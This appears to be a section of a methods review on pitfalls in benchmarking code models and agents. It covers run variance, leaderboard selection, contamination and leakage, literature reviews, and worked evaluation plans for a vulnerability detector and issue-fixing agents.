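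Scores vary more on small groups of tasks. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build web software, compares two setups that differ only after a first attempt has failed, so their first attempts should score the same. However, 113 of 980 first attempts passed under one setup and failed under the other. That many random changes would be expected to move the overall score by only about one point, but results for single projects moved much more. With another model, the score on one project fell from 60% to 25%. A developer who could choose which projects to report could therefore select those with scores that were high by chance.

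Much of the variation between runs comes from borderline tasks, which an agent solves in some runs but not in others. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one mid-range model on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Agents that now solve about 95% of SWE-bench Verified have fewer borderline tasks. Their run-to-run standard deviation can hardly exceed one percentage point, but the gaps between their scores are also small.

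#### Choices that matter more than luck

The choice of scaffold had a much larger effect than the choice of run. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, the scaffold used in training DeepSWE-preview. Devstral-2 solved twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, but the two models were only half a percentage point apart with R2E-Gym. Someone could make DeepSWE-preview look equal to Devstral-2 by reporting only the R2E-Gym results, even without a lucky run.

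Temperature also mattered for some models. With nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both. Researchers can also choose how to score repeated attempts. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, but it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five.

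Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These estimates account for variation between runs, but not for the choice of tasks. Repeating runs is also expensive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes 52 runs for each pairing it tested, but on a single task.

### What the SWE-bench leaderboards record

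SWE-bench's public leaderboards list the results that teams chose to submit. Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, traced 178 entries on the Lite and Verified boards to 80 systems. They searched papers, blogs and LinkedIn posts for details, because submitters don't have to explain how they got their results. Martinez and Franch defend this rule, which lets companies take part without revealing trade secrets, but it also means that readers may not know how many runs a team made before submitting one.

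*What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counted 212 entries on the two boards as of September 18, 2025. The top three scores on Verified were 76.8%, 76.4% and 75.2%. First and third place were eight tasks apart, which is less than the smallest gap that Bjarnason and colleagues found between the best and worst of ten identical runs. The order could easily have changed if each team had run its system again.

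The top score on a leaderboard is probably somewhat too high even if every team ran its system only once, because the first-place system was likely somewhat lucky. This effect is limited to the few systems near the top. The median entry on Verified scored 46.6%, and luck could not plausibly raise it to 76.8%.

Some submitters published weak results. Three universities account for 39 of the 133 Verified entries, and most of the low scores from August 2025 belong to one academic scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, tested with different models. Publishing the whole series lets readers see how much the scores vary. But 51 of the entries came from closed-source systems, which outsiders can't rerun to check whether the published score was typical.

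### Private testing on a chat leaderboard

The best-documented case of testing many variants comes from Chatbot Arena, which is a chat ranking rather than a programming benchmark. Users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 20 points above another is expected to win about 53% of the votes between them.

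In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected random matches from January to March 2025 and identified the companies behind the unnamed models. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. The organisers published scores only for released models, so a company could test many variants and release the one with the highest score.

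The researchers also entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, on the leaderboard themselves. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest in the outcome.

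LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping error margins, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could test variants if there was capacity. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in after the release. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena also planned to mark the rating as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

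The criticism applies even when the margins overlap, because a company that publishes the higher of two chance results gains from chance. How much it gains depends on the number of votes. The identical copies had error margins of about 21 points either way. If 27 equally good variants had margins that wide, the highest-scoring one would be overrated by about 20 points on average. More votes narrow the margins, which probably explains most of the difference between this figure and LMArena's 11 points. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives larger gains, but their paper summarizes it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants and about 50 for 20. LMArena also objects that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily.

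The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first replies missed the main point, that companies could discard variants without publishing their scores. In a longer reply, LMArena argued that helping companies find their best model is good. That is a fair defence of the testing, but not of keeping the other scores secret.

New votes on Chatbot Arena correct a lucky rating because each vote is fresh test data. Nothing similar corrects a lucky score on SWE-bench Verified, since the 500 tasks stay the same and nobody has to run the released system again.

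### Test sets that survived heavy reuse

Evidence from image recognition suggests that reusing a test set does less harm than one might expect. By 2019, researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost a decade. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built new test sets by closely following the original procedures, and ran existing models on them.

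Accuracy fell on the new test, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If models had improved mainly by fitting the old photographs, later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs were probably somewhat harder. Mania and colleagues note that a new test set for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, similarly showed no sign of overfitting.

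One explanation for the limited overfitting to reused test sets is that models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues also suggest that researchers mostly check only whether a new model beats the best existing one, so they extract less information from the test set than someone deliberately trying to overfit it would. They add that test questions with many possible answers, such as ImageNet's, seem harder to overfit than yes/no questions. By that argument, vulnerability detection is less protected against overfitting because it has only two answers.

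Evidence from prediction contests is more mixed. Kaggle, the largest contest site, shows competitors their scores on one part of the test data (the public score) and decides the final ranking on another (the private score). In its Higgs boson contest, with nearly 2,000 participants, the public leader finished eighth. That team had been adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes large gaps between public and private scores, but some of its examples were chosen because their gaps were the largest, so they don't show what is typical. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the top public system on a search engine leaderboard ranked about third or fourth on 45 private queries. Losing a few places matters to contestants, but both public leaders still ranked near the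 top on the private data.

### Whether code benchmarks are as robust

The reassuring results come from much larger tests. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 0.2 points on ImageNet's validation images, compared with about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified. Overfitting is a particular worry for small tests with many submissions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest with abstract puzzles, had released about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Protective software may not help much, since *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that the Ladder can allow severe overfitting on small samples.

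A second difference is that a language model may have trained on the benchmark's public answers, whereas the image classifiers in Recht and colleagues' experiment learned mainly from a known training set. Leakage could therefore have changed the ranking of models on code benchmarks even if repeated testing had done no harm.

*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* contains the closest equivalent for code. It introduced 161 new Python problems and tested 28 models on both these and HumanEval. The rank correlation between the two tests, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Among the ten models with the highest HumanEval scores, it is 0.68. Mistral Large had the highest HumanEval score, 92%, but came fifth on the new problems with 50%. GPT-4o came second on both, with 90% on HumanEval and 63% on the new problems.

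Correlations are usually lower among models of similar strength, and errors of about four points on each test would change the order of the top models even if nobody had overfitted. The new problems are also harder, because their writers looked for ones that a strong model couldn't solve, so the fall from 92% to 50% doesn't measure score inflation. The comparison supports Recht and colleagues' finding for models of very different strength, but it gives little reason to trust the ranking of the top models.

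Comparisons between old and new tasks also can't distinguish selection from contamination. A developer who trained on HumanEval's answers and one who kept whichever checkpoint did best on HumanEval would both see lower scores on new problems. The paper calls choosing checkpoints this way "akin to p-hacking", the habit of trying analyses until one gives a publishable result, but doesn't report how often developers do it. It acknowledges that a developer could treat HumanEval as validation data and real use as the test. That would be legitimate, but the HumanEval score would no longer be a test score.

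### Results that nobody publishes

Selection is the least measured of the three faults, because evaluators rarely record or publish the variants they abandon. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 variants only because Meta tested them on a public website, whereas a team that tries 27 prompts on its own copy of SWE-bench creates no public record of them.

Bjarnason et al. measured how far luck and the choice of scaffold can move a score, and Hu and Tang did the same for the choice of prompt, though on other kinds of task. These measurements show how much an evaluator could gain by selecting results after seeing the scores, but not how many evaluators do it. She et al. list selective reporting of experimental details among the obstacles to reproducing research on code models, but do not estimate how much it inflates scores.

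Companies' choice of benchmarks is slightly more visible. Suppose a company tests its own model and an equally good competitor on ten benchmarks. Its model will lead on about five by chance, and an announcement that includes only those five will suggest that it is clearly better. Outsiders can sometimes fill in the missing results by running public benchmarks themselves, but they can't run internal ones. Ganhotra found internal benchmarks in three product announcements from 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each used one to compare a new model only with their own earlier models, and Cursor headlined its Composer 2.5 announcement with scores on its own benchmark.

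## How common the faults are in published work, and how to avoid them

Researchers have estimated how common these faults are by reading published papers and checking how each team handled its data. Readers can usually tell from a paper whether its authors split the data by date or reported only accuracy, but rarely how many prompts the authors tried and dropped. These reviews therefore probably miss most selection on the test set.

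### Three literature reviews

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers that applied machine learning to computer security, published at four leading conferences over about ten years. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for ten pitfalls, and a third helped settle disagreements. When they were unsure, they gave the authors the benefit of the doubt.

They found data snooping in 73% of the papers. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the same paper, also gives a stricter figure of 57%, which leaves out papers whose authors had partly dealt with the problem. A common mistake was to process the whole dataset before splitting it. For example, a team might calculate how distinctive each word is across all the data, so the numbers its model trains on are partly calculated from the test set.

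Only 10% of the papers clearly tuned their models on test data, and 10% ignored the base rate when interpreting their results (the two groups may overlap). The tuning figure is a minimum, because the reviewers marked a paper as unclear if it didn't describe its tuning.

The team also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 of 135 replied. Of these, 77% agreed that security papers often ignore the base rate, though the review suggests this is far less common. Forty-four percent neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

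The 57% and 73% figures don't apply directly to language models for code. Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative examples rather than at random, and only four of them are about finding vulnerabilities. Even if the sample had been random, the 57% figure would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The review also counts the papers that have a fault without measuring how much the fault raised their scores.

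She et al. searched six academic databases, screened over 100,000 results and kept 67 papers from 2018 to 2023 that study pitfalls in language models for code. Since all 67 are about pitfalls, the survey shows which problems researchers have examined, but not how many ordinary papers have them.

The survey groups pitfalls by the stage of work where they arise. It puts data imbalance under data collection and labelling, and data snooping under system design and learning. It has no separate category for selection on the test set. The closest is low reproducibility, which covers scores that change from run to run.

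The survey's section on data snooping covers overlap between training and test sets that researchers split themselves, such as similar bugs or shared projects. It leaves out contamination of pretraining data, which is now the most important part of the problem. The survey discusses memorisation elsewhere, but as a threat to privacy. It cites an experiment in which 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot, an open code model, contained over 40,000 memorised snippets. A model that can reproduce private code may also be able to reproduce a benchmark.

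They also recommend HumanEval and MBPP as realistic benchmarks because people wrote the tasks by hand, but later searches found solutions to both in training data. For imbalance, they mainly suggest cleaner data and realistic benchmarks, and give little advice on setting a threshold or converting precision to another base rate.

#### What "likely present" means

Evertz and colleagues reviewed newer papers, many of them about commercial chat models. They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024, and kept the 72 security papers in which a language model was essential. About half cover the security and safety of the models themselves rather than software tasks. Two members of a 15-person team independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then discussed their differences. The table shows their results for data leakage.

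| Label | Papers | Share of all 72 | Papers that discuss the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 15 | 21% | 7 |
| Partly present | 5 | 7% | 2 |
| Likely present | 27 | 38% | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 65% | 10 |

"Likely present" means the reviewers had good reason to suspect leakage but no direct evidence. The typical case is a test set that was online before the training cutoff of a model trained on large amounts of web data. By this rule, almost any test of a commercial model on an older public benchmark would get the label, even if the model had memorised nothing.

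The reviewers could mark leakage as "present" without proof of a leak if researchers widely assume that the model was trained on a particular source, such as Wikipedia. They also disagreed more about leakage than about most other pitfalls. Fleiss' kappa was 0.28 for leakage, compared with an average of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 65% is best read as the share of papers in which leakage is a serious possibility, and it is unknown how many papers reported a higher score because of it.

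Evertz and colleagues also give a figure of 57% for leakage in one place, without explaining the difference. They may have left out the five papers labelled "partly present", which would give 42 of 72, or 58%. The same method reproduces the 28% they give for another pitfall. A late change to one paper's label could account for the remaining gap, since 41 of 72 rounds to 57%.

Few authors acknowledge these problems. Only 10 of the 47 papers with possible leakage (21%) discuss it. Across all nine pitfalls, authors discussed 16% of the cases, compared with 22% in the earlier review by Arp and colleagues. These figures give no sign that the earlier warnings made authors more open, but they aren't evidence of a decline either, because the two reviews cover different pitfalls and kinds of paper.

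### What the guidelines recommend

In *Breaking the Silence*, Sallou, Durieux and Panichella (2023) give guidelines for software engineering researchers who use language models. They recommend repeating each experiment, recording the model version and the date, testing on altered code and taking projects from more than one website. They also ask companies to let researchers check whether a particular project was in a model's training data.

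Much of this overlaps with the advice in the literature reviews. Arp and colleagues tell researchers to take account of dates when they split their data. Evertz and colleagues apply this to pretrained models by recommending test data newer than the training cutoff. If that isn't possible, they suggest comparing scores on older and newer items or testing the model's memory. A large drop in scores on newer items is a reason to suspect leakage, but they mistakenly write that it may indicate the absence of leakage.

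Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Evaluators would accompany each score with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the evaluators did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, evaluators would also report a separate score for them.

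Experiments support some of this advice better than the rest.

| Advice | Who gives it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use tasks from after the training cutoff | Evertz and colleagues | DeepSeek's scores collapsed on LeetCode problems from about the time of its release, while GPT-4 Turbo's did not |
| Test on unfamiliar projects | She and colleagues | F1 was 0.11 lower on average for Steenhoek and colleagues' detectors |
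| Repeat the runs | Sallou and colleagues, She and colleagues | Ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2 to 6 points |
| Give the exact model version | Sallou and colleagues, Evertz and colleagues | Two versions of GPT-4 had recalls of 82% and 41% on the same task |
| Compare with a simple method | Arp and colleagues | A simple linear classifier beat the neural detector VulDeePecker on its own dataset |
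| Test on altered code | Sallou and colleagues | A trial with two bugs gave mixed results |
| Publish an audit trail | Ganhotra | No direct test |

The GPT-4 result comes from an experiment by Evertz and colleagues on detecting hateful posts. The version with the lower recall also had the higher precision, 96% compared with 87%, so it seems to have been stricter about labelling posts as hateful. A threshold chosen for one version may therefore be wrong for the next. Yet 62 of the 72 papers they reviewed used at least one model without identifying it precisely enough for others to repeat the work.

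Sallou and colleagues tried some of their own advice on two bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 ten times to write tests for each faulty method. For one method, the tests covered 70% of the code's branches on average, but the middle half of the results spanned 27.5 percentage points. After they renamed each method and its parameters and removed the explanatory comments, coverage hardly changed for one bug, but none of the new tests compiled for the other.

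The second result may show that ChatGPT had relied on memory, but the changes also made the task harder. The comments could have helped anyone understand the code, and the team had renamed a method called `reciprocal` to `complementary`, which means something else. Changing one thing at a time, and making the same changes to code too new for the model to have seen, would help separate the two explanations.

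The evidence for using several websites is also weak. Sallou and colleagues cite an experiment in which tests written by models covered over 69% of branches on HumanEval, which is on GitHub, and 2% on SF110, a set of Java projects from the older site SourceForge. HumanEval's short, self-contained functions are much easier to test than parts of a large Java project, so difficulty could explain most of the gap.

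### Where the advice conflicts

The hardest conflict to resolve is between publishing data and keeping tests secret. Xinyu She and colleagues want researchers to publish their code, datasets and evaluation scripts so that others can check the results. But public tests can leak into training data, and faulty tasks can go unnoticed if the tests are secret.

A team can get most of the benefits of both a private and a public test by publishing in stages. Before the evaluation, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the test files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. After the evaluation, it publishes the tasks, the results and the models' answers. Outsiders can then check the work, but the test is no longer suitable for models trained after that date. If the code has to stay private, an outside reviewer can inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

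Benchmark builders can also add a canary string, a unique random sequence of characters, to every file they publish. Developers who want to keep the benchmark out of their training data can search for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on text that included it. But the string doesn't keep a task out of training data if developers don't filter for it, or if someone copies the task without it. Filtering also misses the gold patch in the project's own repository, because the files there don't contain the string.

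Evertz and colleagues consider it a pitfall to use the same prompt for every model, because a prompt that suits one model may put another at a disadvantage. They found problems with prompts in 23 of the 72 papers and recommend optimising the prompt for each model. But each additional prompt tried is another chance to pick one that scores well by luck. Teams can follow the recommendation safely if they compare prompts only on validation data and try the same number for each model.

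Recommendations also differ on which benchmarks to use. She et al. recommend standard benchmarks so that results are comparable. Arp et al. warn that researchers gradually learn what works on a well-known test set, even if they never train on it, and recommend adding newer data. Reporting separate scores for the standard benchmark and the newer data satisfies both aims.

Evertz and colleagues would ideally use only models whose training data is fully known, while Sallou and colleagues recommend testing both open and closed models. Testing both is more practical when people want to know how well a commercial product works. Researchers can then search for leaks directly in the open model and use it as a comparison.

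### A worked plan for a vulnerability detector

Suppose a team wants to use a closed chat model, available only through its developer's servers, to find vulnerable C functions. The model finished training in January 2026 and came out in March. The team can't search the training data, so it has to rely on dates and the model's behaviour. The figures in this plan are invented.

1. **Define the use and the base rate.** The detector is meant for projects it has never seen. From past security reports, the team estimates that 1% of functions in such projects are vulnerable. It decides to calculate precision for base rates of 0.3% and 3% as well.
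2. **Split by project and date.** For validation, the team collects 150 vulnerable functions that developers repaired between April and July 2026, and 8,000 ordinary functions from the same 30 projects. For the test, it collects 200 vulnerable functions repaired between August and November, and 10,000 ordinary functions, from 40 other projects. One person keeps the test set where the rest of the team can't open it.
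3. **Remove near-duplicates.** That person runs a program that ignores names and formatting. It deletes test functions that closely match a validation function or an example in a prompt, and keeps one function from each group of copies within the test. The person then adds new functions to replace the deleted ones.
4. **Fix the prompt and threshold.** The team writes 12 prompts that ask the model to rate each function's risk from 0 to 100. For each prompt, it sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most 40 of the 8,000 harmless validation functions, or 0.5%. It keeps the prompt that finds the most vulnerable functions and writes down the exact model version, the prompt, the threshold and the planned number of runs.
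5. **Probe for memory.** The team gives the model the first half of 300 validation functions and asks for the rest. It also runs the finished detector on vulnerabilities that developers repaired before 2026, to see whether recall is higher on those than on the newer ones.
6. **Run the test.** The team runs the finished detector five times on the whole test set and averages the results.
7. **Report everything.** The team publishes the average, the spread between runs, confidence intervals and the validation results for all 12 prompts.

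No step removes a fault completely.

| Step | Fault it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Data imbalance | The estimate may be wrong, since nobody knows of every vulnerability |
| Split by date | Contamination | The vulnerable code may be old enough to be in the training data, even if its repair is not |
| Split by project | Leakage of a project's habits through prompts and tuning | The model may know the projects from pretraining |
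| Near-duplicates | Leakage between validation and test data | Rewritten copies, and copies in the pretraining data |
| Prompt and threshold | Selection on the test set | The chosen prompt may not be the best one |
| Memory probe | Contamination that the dates didn't prevent | Memory that the model can use but not recite |
| Repeated test runs | Selection of a lucky run | Luck in which functions are in the test |
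| Full report | Selection that readers can't see | Readers have to trust the team's records |

Step 2 should use the date the vulnerability became public, which is often shortly before or after the fix. A function may have contained a flaw for ten years and appear many times in the model's training data. That is acceptable if nobody had publicly identified the flaw before the model's release. The team should therefore check bug reports and security advisories as well as the date of the fix.

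The team also shouldn't drop functions from the test because their labels are uncertain or because they are long. Arp and colleagues warn against removing cases with uncertain labels, because such cases will occur in real use. Evertz and colleagues found that 65% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens, the most that some older models can process at once, so a test without them would cover only about a third of the vulnerable functions.

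Correcting labels after the test needs similar care. If the team rechecks only the false alarms, it may find that some are real vulnerabilities, and every such correction improves the detector's score. It should also recheck a random sample of the functions that the detector didn't flag, since some of those may be vulnerable.

#### Reading the memory probe

If the model completes none of the 300 functions, it can probably recite fewer than 1% of such functions, though it may still recognise flaws in code it can't recite.

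The comparison with older vulnerabilities measures the effect on recall more directly, but older vulnerabilities may be easier to find. If possible, the team should check this by running the same comparison on an open model whose training ended before the older vulnerabilities were fixed.

These checks also send code to the company, which might use it to train later models. The team should send only the functions, never the labels or the repairs, and check what the company's terms allow. It's safest to treat the test set as fresh only for the model version the team tested.

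#### Reading the result

Suppose the best of the 12 prompts found 36% of the vulnerable functions in the validation data but only 30% of those in the test data. Choosing the best prompt could explain the whole drop. With 150 vulnerable functions in the validation data, the best of 12 equally good prompts would score about 6 points above its true recall on average, if the prompts' errors were independent. Publishing 36% would have meant reporting a score from the same data used to choose the prompt.

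The false-positive rate on the test set is 0.6%, slightly above the cap of 0.5%. The team must report this rate and leave the threshold unchanged, because adjusting it now would mean tuning on the test set.

With a base rate of 1%, a project with 10,000 functions has 100 vulnerable ones. The detector would find 30 of them and raise about 59 false alarms, for a precision of 34%. With the same error rates, precision would be 13% at a base rate of 0.3% and 61% at 3%. A wrong base rate could therefore change the estimated precision more than any of the team's work on its prompts.

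The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 37% for recall and 0.5% to 0.8% for the false-positive rate.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because functions from the same project tend to be similar. The team can account for this by resampling whole projects. It draws 40 projects at random from the 40 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates recall. After doing this several thousand times, it reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

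An evaluation of a vulnerability detector should also test a very simple baseline, such as flagging the longest functions until the number of alarms matches the detector's. If the baseline finds almost as many vulnerabilities, the detector may be doing little more than measuring function length.

### A shorter plan for issue-fixing agents

An issue-fixing agent doesn't need a threshold, but it can find answers during the test and the tests themselves may be unfair. A team could proceed as follows:

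1. Collect issues that developers reported and fixed after the model's release, and record each task's project, programming language and estimated difficulty. This limits contamination and makes imbalance visible, though the newest tasks may be few.
2. Ask reviewers to compare each issue with its hidden tests before any agent attempts the task. They repair or remove tasks whose tests require something the issue doesn't mention. This reduces the advantage of remembering the original fix, though reviewers will miss some flaws.
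3. Remove all repository history from after the issue, and block web access except for software packages. This closes the known routes to the answer, but an agent may find another.
4. Develop the prompt and scaffold on other tasks. Fix the model version, the time limit, the number of attempts and the number of runs before the test. This prevents selection on the test set, provided that nobody tries the test privately first.
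5. Run every task the planned number of times, read the logs of successful runs for signs of copying, and report the average with its interval. With 120 tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is still about 4.6 points, however many times the team repeats them.

The order of the second and fifth steps matters. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently. That was a sensible way to find faulty tests, but removing only those tasks would have raised o3's score, probably by more than it raised the scores of other models that failed on different tasks. A team that finds a faulty task after the evaluation should apply the same check to tasks that the agent passed and publish the scores with and without the faulty tasks.

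The team can then publish the kind of audit trail that Ganhotra proposes, with a verdict on each task and a separate score for tasks that show no sign of leakage. Those tasks may be harder or easier than the rest, so the separate score is most useful if the team also reports it for other agents. Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for their internal benchmarks. Companies could keep the tasks private and still do this by publishing the number of tasks, the review procedure and the results for every model tested, and by letting an outside reviewer check a random sample of them.
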